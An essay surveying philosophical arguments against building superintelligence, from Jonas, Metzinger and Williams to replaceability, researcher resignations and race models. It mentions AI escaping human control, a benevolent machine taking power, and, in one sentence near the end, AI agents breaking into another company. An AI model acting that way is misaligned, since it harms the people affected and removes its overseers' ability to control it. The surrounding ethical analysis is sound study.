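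Jonas's central rule is that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He also stated it positively, revising Kant's categorical imperative to say that people should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", as transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) translates it. He included the word "genuine" because future people must keep their autonomy and dignity as well as survive.

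Suppose a machine had a 99 per cent chance of ending all disease and a one per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability might accept the bet if the benefit seemed large enough. Jonas would refuse it, because he thought humanity could live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He opposed the belief, which the Claremont Review of Books calls meliorism, that people must improve the human lot no matter what. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means deliberately imagining disasters, because people often discover what they value by seeing it under threat.

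The rule needs a standard for which forecasts count, since it is easy to imagine a way for a new technology to end the world. On a strict reading, Jonas's rule would have forbidden the first atomic test, because the Los Alamos physicists could not completely rule out igniting the atmosphere. A workable version would count only forecasts that informed people hold for reasons they can state. Warnings about superintelligence meet this standard better than most, because some come from people like Hinton who helped create the field.

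A bigger difficulty comes from an exception that Jonas allowed. He thought a statesman may risk everything to escape ruin, as when a country fights for its survival, but never just to make things better. Some people who want superintelligence think it could save humanity from a plague or a nuclear war. If they are right, there is a grave forecast both for building it and for forgoing it. Nobody can then apply the rule without comparing the two forecasts, which requires probabilities that Jonas thought nobody could calculate.

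The part of Jonas's rule about survival applies only until someone refutes the grave forecast, and it covers engineered plagues as well as superintelligence. It differs from Joy's case mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the builder and does not count benefits. The part about humanity's "essence" could be permanent, because even a perfectly safe machine might leave people without the autonomy Jonas wanted to protect. But people disagree about what is essential. Max More of the Extropy Institute would welcome changes that Jonas would consider a loss of humanity.

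Critics have accused Jonas of authoritarianism because he suggested that an ecological crisis might call for tyranny and noble lies. At least one defender reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing willingly while they still can. The accusation identifies a problem, because almost any measure seems justified if nothing can outweigh the survival of the species. Jonas's best defence is that his rule requires human life to remain "genuine" as well as to continue, and a tyranny that saved humanity but took away its autonomy would break the first requirement.

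### Risk without consent

Jonas's rule would hold even if everyone alive voted for the gamble, because they would be gambling with later generations too. A more familiar objection to superintelligence is that nobody has held the vote:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they have agreed to it.
2. Anyone who builds a superintelligence under present conditions exposes everybody to such a risk.
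3. Most people have not agreed.
4. So it is wrong to build one without their agreement.

The second premise depends on evidence, and people who think the danger is imaginary will reject it. The first premise needs more defense than it seems to. Drivers expose pedestrians to a risk of death without asking permission, and airlines do the same to everyone under a flight path. Requiring the consent of everyone exposed to a risk would rule out much of ordinary life.

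In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a way to tell these cases apart. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less meets this standard. Most people who bear the risk also benefit from cars, the law makes drivers pass a test and carry insurance, and voters can change the speed limit. A race to build superintelligence meets it much less well. Someone in a village without electricity bears the same risk of extinction as the developers but has much less say in what they do, and no insurer could compensate anyone afterwards. The risk may also be far larger than the risks people accept elsewhere, since even a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

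So the example of driving narrows the argument but does not refute it. The narrower claim is that people must not impose large risks outside any fair arrangement. This applies to a laboratory that makes a flu virus more contagious as well as to a company that trains a superintelligence, and the risk need not be one of extinction.

Agreement is harder to define. Unanimous consent is impossible, if only because babies cannot give it, so requiring it would amount to a permanent ban. It would also rule out many things that most people want governments to do. Elected governments could agree on behalf of their citizens, as they do when they go to war, but American voters cannot agree on behalf of Nigerians. A treaty would come closer to including everyone affected. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a lower standard and calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus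 on safety and strong public support. Under any of these standards short of unanimity, the objection ends once people agree, so it is an argument for a moratorium.

It could also end without a vote, if the risk fell to a level that people already accept from one another. A yes vote would not settle everything. A man dying of cancer might accept a ten per cent chance of death for a ten per cent chance of a cure, and the mother of a healthy child might refuse. If the man's side wins, the mother still carries a risk that she rejected. The man could complain in turn that nobody asked him whether he was willing to wait. But the mother's complaint is stronger, at least for anyone who thinks that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them, because the developers would be putting her child in danger and nobody caused the man's cancer.

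### Minds that might suffer

All of this concerns what a machine might do to people. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, worries about what people might do to machines. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, called for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology" until 2050. Phenomenology here means conscious experience, so he wanted to ban research that aims at creating artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. His case comes to this:

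1. A conscious machine might suffer.
2. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which machines would suffer or how to prevent it.
3. People could copy a suffering machine in enormous numbers.
4. It is wrong to risk creating suffering on that scale without knowing how to prevent it.
5. So people should not do research that aims at machine consciousness or knowingly risks it until they know much more.

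Metzinger calls the danger an "explosion of negative phenomenology". On his account, a being must meet four conditions to suffer: it must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that feel bad to it, and be unable to recognise that the self it experiences is only a model. A person in pain can't see the self that hurts as a model made by her brain, so she can't avoid experiencing the pain as her own. If this account is right, engineers might one day build a conscious machine that could not suffer, by making sure it failed one of the other three conditions.

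Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects to the whole proposal, arguing that it rests on a kind of category error common in discussions of AI. Krzanowski describes machine consciousness as a set of cognitive-like capacities that could make machines better at many human tasks. A machine might have such capacities and feel nothing, in which case nobody would have harmed it. This is a good reason not to be alarmed when an engineering paper uses the word "conscious". But it doesn't show that no machine could ever feel anything, and the argument for the moratorium requires only a real possibility that one could.

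People who have children also create beings that will certainly suffer. But parents know roughly what a human life is like, and most people are glad to have theirs. An engineer does not know even roughly what a machine's life is like, and might run a million copies before finding out. A critic could answer that the copies might be blissful, but Metzinger thinks we have a duty to minimise the risk of suffering. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness would need to know whether happiness or suffering is more likely, and nobody knows that.

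How much the moratorium covers depends on the words "knowingly risks." If it forbade only deliberate attempts to build a conscious machine, it would stop only a few laboratories. But a company that thinks its next language model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious is knowingly taking a risk, and on that reading the ban covers the whole AI industry. Asking the model whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the matter, because a system trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

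The proposal restricts machines according to whether they might be conscious, not how intelligent they are. It would permit a superintelligence that definitely felt nothing and forbid a robot that could feel fear as a mouse does. The moratorium is explicitly temporary. It would run until 2050, but Metzinger wants researchers to keep refining it in the light of evidence, and they might lift it earlier or extend it. Researchers could learn much of what they need to know without creating artificial consciousness, by studying which physical processes produce experience in people and animals. This partly answers the worry that the ban would prevent people from ever learning enough to lift it.

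### Rule by a well-meaning machine

Joy borrowed from Kaczynski an account of how people might slide into dependence on machines. The account leaves a moral question open, because a society could depend on machines that ran it extremely well. Someone who still objects has to argue along these lines:

1. It matters that people govern themselves, as well as that someone governs them well.
2. If a superintelligence existed, it would end up making the decisions that matter, by taking power or because people kept deferring to it.
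3. People who cannot understand or reverse those decisions do not govern themselves, however good the decisions are.
4. So it would be wrong to build a superintelligence, even a safe and benevolent one.

The first premise is old. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave lives well only as long as the master allows it. A master who could never turn cruel would pose no threat, but he would still be in charge, and that seems to be a problem in itself. Parents, for example, would probably worry about a grown-up son who still let them make all his decisions, even if they always decided well.

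A sceptic could say that people already hand over decisions constantly, but they can take back the authority they give. A patient who trusts a surgeon can get a second opinion, and a legislature that lets a central bank set interest rates can abolish the bank. OpenAI's concern that even an aligned system might escape human control suggests that authority given to AI would be harder to take back.

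The second premise is more doubtful. A system that cared about human self-government might decline to govern. It could answer questions, warn of disasters and otherwise leave people to make their own mistakes. The objector can reply that people would then be free only by the machine's permission, as they would be under a kind master. This reply is reasonable if the machine could take over at any time, but less so if engineers can build a system that lacks the means to take over. Whether they can is a technical question.

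All of humanity might also vote to be ruled, and that vote would itself be an act of self-government. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give freedom up. Even someone who rejects this view about individuals can object to a whole society giving up its freedom, because the voters would bind their grandchildren, who would have no way to hold another vote.

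Better alignment makes this objection stronger, since people are more likely to defer to a machine that is nearly always right. It is therefore the best candidate for justifying a permanent prohibition, and it fits superintelligence more closely than the other arguments do. Weaker systems raise the same problem only where people let them run something important and lose the ability to take back control. The objection would fail if people could keep real power to overrule the machine. It also has little force for those who never had self-government to lose. A political prisoner might gladly accept a kind machine in place of a cruel ruler, and a parent whose child is dying may think a cure is worth losing a good deal of autonomy.

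### When "I can't" is a moral conclusion

Opponents of superintelligence sometimes say not only that it would be wrong to build, but that they could not build it. An engineer who says this may know exactly how to do the work, so she doesn't mean that she lacks the ability. She also means more than that she has weighed the reasons and found those against building it slightly stronger.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this use of "can't" in *Moral Incapacity* (1993). Someone who can't lift a rock may try and fail, but someone who can't betray a friend doesn't try, because when she considers it, she concludes from what she cares about that she can't. The incapacity covers only what she does knowingly. She might still betray the friend by accident, just as a programmer who could never work on a superintelligence might find that her code has ended up in one.

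In *Rationality and the Unthinkable* (1988), Harry Frankfurt called an action unthinkable for a person when she cannot bring herself to will it and would not want to be able to. He also described a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then discovers that she cannot do it. Similarly, an engineer might accept every argument that a careful company should build superintelligence before a careless one does, and still be unable to take a job building it. Frankfurt would not call this weakness of will, because she is glad that she cannot do it.

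In this sense, someone can find it morally impossible to build a capability that is technically feasible. The advantage is that they don't have to defend their refusal again each time somebody offers a new reason to build it. Oppenheimer's new justification for continuing after Germany surrendered would not have persuaded a physicist who found building the bomb unthinkable.

A moral reaction that doesn't respond to new reasons is a disadvantage when those reasons are good. People once found dissecting corpses unthinkable, and medicine was worse for it. Weizenbaum relied on such a reaction when he called some uses of computers obscene, and McCarthy asked him to define obscenity and to explain how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing it. The question deserved an answer, because McCarthy also feared that people would use the word as a reason to prevent research. Weizenbaum's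 examples show what disgusted him, but a student who doesn't feel that disgust can't use them to tell which other uses are obscene.

Weizenbaum wrote that anyone with a firm sense of their own identity has no need to ask how to act. McCarthy thought the remark would attract would-be priests eager to judge whether others knew who they were. This puzzled Weizenbaum, who had meant that nobody needs an expert to tell them right from wrong. Weizenbaum's remark fairly describes someone with a moral incapacity. But McCarthy had as firm a sense of his own identity as Weizenbaum did, and he saw nothing obscene in a computer psychiatrist that worked.

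Honest people who share a value can still reach opposite conclusions. In 1986, when Weizenbaum criticized researchers who worked on defence, McCarthy replied that he believed work on missile defence made nuclear war less likely, and that the moral criticism was unwarranted unless Weizenbaum dealt with that belief. Both men presumably wanted to avoid nuclear war. If someone thinks his work makes nuclear war less likely, telling him that you couldn't bring yourself to do it gives him no reason to stop.

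A moral incapacity therefore constrains only the people who have it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, whose plans for computer therapy Weizenbaum had attacked, did not share Weizenbaum's revulsion and later sold a program for treating depression. Companies don't have moral incapacities in Williams's sense, though some of their staff may. A founder who finds a project unthinkable can write a prohibition into the company's charter, but a later board can remove it.

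## "If I refuse, someone else will build it"

The replaceability argument is that refusing harmful work changes nothing, because someone else will do it. If an engineer refuses a project on moral grounds, her employer may find someone else within a month. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, used the argument about arms sales in 2002, saying that the result of stopping would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don’t do it somebody else will*). Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself for his life's work on AI with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

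A stronger version of the argument adds that someone else would build it worse. AI companies rely on this version when they argue that careful developers should build the most capable systems before careless ones do.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams argued against the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. He described George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless. He also knows that if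 George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

If only consequences count, George should accept the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams complained that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, would find this answer obvious. He thought their reasoning left out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". In a companion example, soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor called Jim agrees to shoot one himself. If Jim refuses and the captain says that this leaves him no alternative, the captain is lying, because the soldiers, like George's zealous rival, have aims of their own.

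### The arithmetic

George's older friend is certain that someone else will take the job if George refuses, but people in real jobs can seldom be so certain. Suppose the work does 10 units of harm if George does it, 12 if a replacement does it, and none if the post stays empty. If a replacement appears with probability *p*, refusing leads to an expected harm of 12*p*, so refusing is better when *p* is below about 83 per cent. At 50 per cent, refusing cuts the expected harm from 10 to 6. At 95 per cent, refusing raises it to 11.4.

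So the argument that someone else will do the work succeeds only if the replacement would do more harm than George. Otherwise, refusing can't make things worse, even if someone else is certain to take the job. If the replacement would do only slightly more harm, George has to be nearly sure that the replacement would take it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover also judged actions by their consequences, but he doubted that this excused weapons scientists. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) pointed out that the same excuse would cover hired killers and torturers, since someone can always be found to take those jobs. He didn't think it helped to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a full description of George's action has to mention the man waiting to replace him. If every chemist in exactly that position took the job, the results might be just what the older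 man predicts. Glover proposed counting all the effects of refusing, including several that the simple sum leaves out.

Refusing can reduce harm by delaying the work. Even if someone is certain to fill the post, leaving it empty for a fifth of the programme cuts the replacement's harm from 12 units to 9.6, provided nobody makes up the lost time. Refusing then leads to less harm than accepting. A delay helps most when other people use it to prepare defences or pass laws.

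The effect of refusing also depends on where the replacement comes from. If he leaves another weapons laboratory, weapons research as a whole is still one chemist short, but if he leaves a vaccine laboratory, the world loses some vaccine research. Glover added that a scrupulous scientist who turns the job down may do something useful instead, whereas the other candidates probably wouldn't have. All this matters more where skill is scarce, because a company can replace an ordinary programmer more easily than one of the few people who know how to train a leading model.

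Refusals also influence other people. A candidate who turns down the job on principle, rather than losing it to George, makes weapons work slightly less respectable and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Sometimes each refusal makes the next more likely, just as each sale of a falling currency makes others readier to sell. Glover called these cases spirals, and admitted that nobody can tell in advance where one will start.

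George might hope to do some good from inside. Glover imagined a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being sacked. He warned that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life, and that a man disgusted with himself may lose the moral concern that led him to take the job. An insider who argues openly avoids the deceit, but he has influence only if his colleagues listen.

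These effects change the probability below which refusing is better:

| Change to George's case | Refusing lowers expected harm when *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| The replacement would do 20 units of harm | 50% |
| George's influence inside cuts his own harm to 6 | 50% |
| George's example prevents 1 unit of harm elsewhere | 92% |
| The post stands empty for a fifth of the programme | Any value |

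Nobody can measure these quantities, and modest changes in them reverse the answer. The person estimating *p* also usually has a financial stake in the estimate. Glover thought the side effects normally gave very good reasons against weapons work, but he allowed that they might favor it for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

People often confuse replaceability with the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover answered that claim with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but the village still goes hungry. So a researcher who is one of a thousand on a dangerous project can't treat her contribution as zero just because it is undetectable. She can still argue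 that a replacement would have contributed the same.

### Complicity and clean hands

Many people think George has a reason not to make weapons even if his refusal saves nobody. A getaway driver is no less guilty because the gang had another driver available. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who knowingly take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it regardless of how much difference their part made. Glover discussed a similar rule, which he named after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help.

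Glover objected that keeping one's hands clean in this way harms other people. George would do none of the harm himself, but the victims would suffer 12 units of harm from his replacement instead of 10 from him. To show what he disliked, Glover retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion because she once gave one to a beggar. Other sinners grab hold of her to get out too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

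Williams had expected this charge, which he called "self-indulgent squeamishness". He replied that it gives George no new reason to accept the job. Those who make it are only asking him to weigh his revulsion like any other unpleasant feeling, when to George it expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. Glover answered that such judgements can be mistaken. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for lying in bed on a Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the feeling. But George, unlike the atheist, can give a reason for what he feels, which is that the weapons would kill people. "Self-indulgent" is also an odd description of someone who turns down money his family badly needs.

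In *The moral problem of worse actors*, Wisor (2014) tests both positions on extreme cases. A commander has orders to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers. If he refuses, his deputy will kill the same villagers and break someone else's finger. Anyone who counts only total harm has to say the commander must lead the massacre, which is absurd. But if George's refusal led to a weapon that killed hundreds of millions, it would be just as hard to say that this had no bearing on his choice. Wisor concludes that both the wrongness of the act and the harm a replacement would do count, but he offers no formula for weighing them.

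This defeats Blair's version of the argument even without a formula. If the replacement would do about the same harm, there is no benefit to weigh against the wrongness of taking part. Doing something seriously wrong could be justified only if the replacement would be much worse.

### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat first accepted the replaceability argument but later stopped believing that it applied. He wrote that using his knowledge to make a weapon of mass destruction "was abhorrent to me" (quoted in Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*). But he knew that other scientists might not share his scruples, according to the biographical sketch *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008), and he feared a German bomb. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled persuading himself that the Allies needed the weapon only to deter Hitler from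 using one.

This reason could stop applying. At Los Alamos, Rotblat soon doubted that the Germans could build a bomb, but he stayed in case they found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before. "I decided that my presence there was no longer justified, and I resigned," he later said, as quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Oppenheimer and the others knew this by May 1945 at the latest, but kept working.

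There is no sign that Rotblat's departure slowed the bomb, which his former colleagues tested the following July. He couldn't influence them by example either. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement, the authorities had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and he was not free to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving. American officials nearly stopped him from going, according to an interview record at Digital Commonwealth.

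Joseph Rotblat's later work had more influence than his departure from Los Alamos. According to Portside, he taught the public about nuclear weapons and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Having left may have given him more authority, but it wasn't necessary for that kind of work, since Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos and stayed, also became a prominent campaigner for arms control.

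### "Better us than them"

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, described the careful builder's reasoning when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but think they must build the technology despite the risk, because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Yeniçağ's article *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces most of his statement in Turkish. Coxon is a critic, but Amodei himself argues similarly that refusing to build AI would hand it to authoritarian powers.

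The laboratory in George's case has one vacancy, so if George takes it, the zealot can't. Wisor limits the problem of worse actors to cases like this, where doing the harmful thing yourself stops someone else from doing it. He excludes arms dealers in a war zone, because each extra dealer may just mean more guns. AI companies are more like the arms dealers than like George, since OpenAI, Google and Meta train models whether or not Anthropic does.

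Suppose a careless developer has a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful developer replaced the careless one, the risk would fall from 12 to 10 per cent. If both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 21 per cent. The careful developer would have to cut its rival's risk from 12 per cent to about 2 per cent to make the total risk no higher than if it had refused to build.

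A company might reduce the danger from its rivals by inventing safety methods they adopt, persuading governments to regulate, or hiring the people a careless rival needs. A company that defends itself this way should give evidence that it has such influence, because being more careful than its competitors isn't enough. For example, Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, but OpenAI kept building, so the world had one more leading developer.

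Wisor also thinks that people who do objectionable work to keep someone worse from doing it take on extra duties. They should say publicly that the work is objectionable, press for rules that would remove the need for them to do it, and compensate those it harms. If George keeps accepting promotions and then moves to an even worse weapons maker, nobody should believe that he does the work reluctantly.

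A company can face a similar test. If it builds dangerous systems only because others would, it should welcome a law that stopped everyone. Amodei's support for a government power to halt development temporarily counts in his favour. But he also calls a general halt undesirable, partly because AI's benefits are so great. To the extent that this is his reason, he would want to build AI even without rivals, and "better us than them" isn't his justification for building it.

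### Resigning from an AI company

Coxon explained on X why he resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Indulgexpress, *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

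He didn't claim to be irreplaceable, and he accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race. He hoped for something closer to one of Glover's spirals, in which enough people refuse that American laboratories agree on a slower pace. He also thought only extraordinary confidence that no better course existed could justify rushing to solve alignment in the middle of a race.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but feared that pressure to move fast would lead teams to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could be used to justify pushing ahead. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which relays the interview, reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI.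 Leaving before then makes it harder to attribute his warning to self-interest.

The Free Press Journal reported that the post had more than 115 million views, so Coxon sent the public signal that Rotblat could not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior employees rarely concede so much in public.

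It is much less clear that the resignation changed what any company did. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month, but OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Coxon himself thought such incidents had made agreements between laboratories more feasible, so nobody can separate the effect of his post from that of the attack.

Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier departure from OpenAI, in 2024, had a clearer result. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. This reduced the financial risk of speaking out for employees who left later, but it didn't stop the company from training more capable models.

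The evidence that staying helps is no better. Coxon saw no compromises on safety at Anthropic, perhaps because of careful insiders, but he was there for only four months, and the pressure he feared may not have arrived yet. Someone who stays to have influence could at least decide in advance what would make her leave. Rotblat didn't have to do this at Los Alamos, because his reason for joining also determined when he should leave.

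## Races between developers and the limits of stopping alone

Jacob Coxon feared that pressure to move fast would lead even a careful company to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modelled that pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams that would all prefer a safe race end up in a dangerous one, and no team can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

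### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's precautions. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

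Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with µ = 1 have chosen the same level of safety, *s*, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains *s* points on average. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those races it is now a point more likely to cause a disaster, which loses it half a point on average. Each team therefore benefits from lowering its safety whenever *s* is above one half, and both end up at one half, where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both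 had kept to total safety, each would still have won half the time, without a disaster. In general, *n* teams settle at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that exceeds 1.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
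| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them always makes it safer. A wider range of skill also makes it safer, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. In that case, with enmity *e* = 0.5 and a skill range of µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

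Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is known to all, the runner-up can see whether cutting its own precautions would put it ahead. If the two are bitter rivals, the leader can deter this only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead, so a narrower lead means less safety. A leader who is ahead by 0.2 can have a safety level of at most 0.2, which means at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

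The model simplifies a great deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts every firm equally, leaving each with zero. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a different race, in which the danger falls only on the developer who ignored safety. That is reasonable for a company ruined by its own faulty product, but not for human extinction. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can reach total safety by going slower. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, and if they are right, a slow race could end as badly as a fast one.

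The same assumptions can be applied to a case the paper doesn't work out, in which one of the two bitter rivals commits itself to total safety. Suppose the other team believes the promise. It is now under less pressure and does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. The careful team also gains, because it now wins a third of the races safely, whereas before it won half of them and half of those wins were disasters. But if the rival doesn't believe the promise and stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster is still about 44 per cent and the careful team wins only one race in eight.

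In this model, restraint by one developer can do a lot of good, but nearly all of the good comes from how the rival responds. The benefit also shrinks as more teams join the race. If one of five teams that know nothing of each other's strength drops out, the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to 75 per cent.

### Dilemma or assurance

People who think any developer would lose by stopping usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the original story, two prisoners would both do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed. But each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess. If the AI race is like this, each developer will build even though both would prefer that neither did.

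A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes two people who see the race roughly as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that if the race is close, any arms control would be very unstable, since falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Hunter Ash, who doesn't share the worries of AI safety campaigners, argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide to the AI race. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the campaigners' view, making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

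Whether they are right depends on the payoffs and the chance of catastrophe. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both refrain. A developer that builds alone gets 5 if the AI works and −10 if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, the expected payoff from building alone is 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*. This is more than 3 only when *q* is below 2 in 15, or about 13 per cent.

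To complete the game, suppose a developer gets 0 if its rival builds alone and succeeds. If both build, each is equally likely to win and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. One developer's average results are then:

| What happens | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 3 |
| It builds, its rival refrains | 4.25 | 2 |
| Both build | 1.9 | 0 |
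| It refrains, its rival builds | −0.5 | −2 |

At 5 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and get 1.9, when both would have got 3 by refraining. At 20 per cent, building is better only if the rival builds too, so a developer that expects its rival to refrain will also refrain. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a rabbit if they doubt that the other will stay at his post.

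The difference matters because developers in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheats, while those in an assurance game mainly need to know what the other side is doing. How sure they need to be depends on the chance of catastrophe. When that chance is 20 per cent, a developer should refrain if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. At 50 per cent, being about 19 per cent sure is enough.

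*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is what a developer gains by winning and *D* is what it loses in a catastrophe, both measured against mutual restraint. In the example above, *W* is 2 and *D* is 13. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good.

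Readers of the post disputed these values. One suggested that the gain from winning might exceed the loss from doom, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own ends. That reader thought few real decision-makers reason this way, but pointed to a more ordinary motive. A powerful person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might believe that a delay would mean their own death. That person could be in a prisoner's dilemma while the citizens they govern are in an assurance game.

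### When nobody trusts anybody

A low threshold doesn't guarantee restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from standard investment theory, in which the risk of a costly mistake is a reason to wait. It then models a race in which the winner gets a large advantage but everyone shares the catastrophe. In the model, the players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe.

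The table shows how that can happen. At a 20 per cent risk, a developer whose rival is sure to build gets 0 by building and −2 by refraining. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, both figures would fall, but building would still be better by exactly 2, because the developer suffers the catastrophe either way. Greater danger makes a developer far more willing to stop if it trusts its rival to stop, but has no effect on one that is certain its rival will go ahead. Frightening developers about superintelligence is therefore a poor substitute for showing them that their rivals have stopped.

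This result depends on the second developer adding no danger of its own. If each project carries a separate 20 per cent risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 36 per cent, and the advantage of joining the race disappears. At any higher risk, refraining is better even against a rival who is building. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same general point in its author's comments. The point may not apply if the first superintelligence can prevent a second, as the post assumes, but it applies well to the years before anyone has one, when every extra laboratory can have its own accidents.

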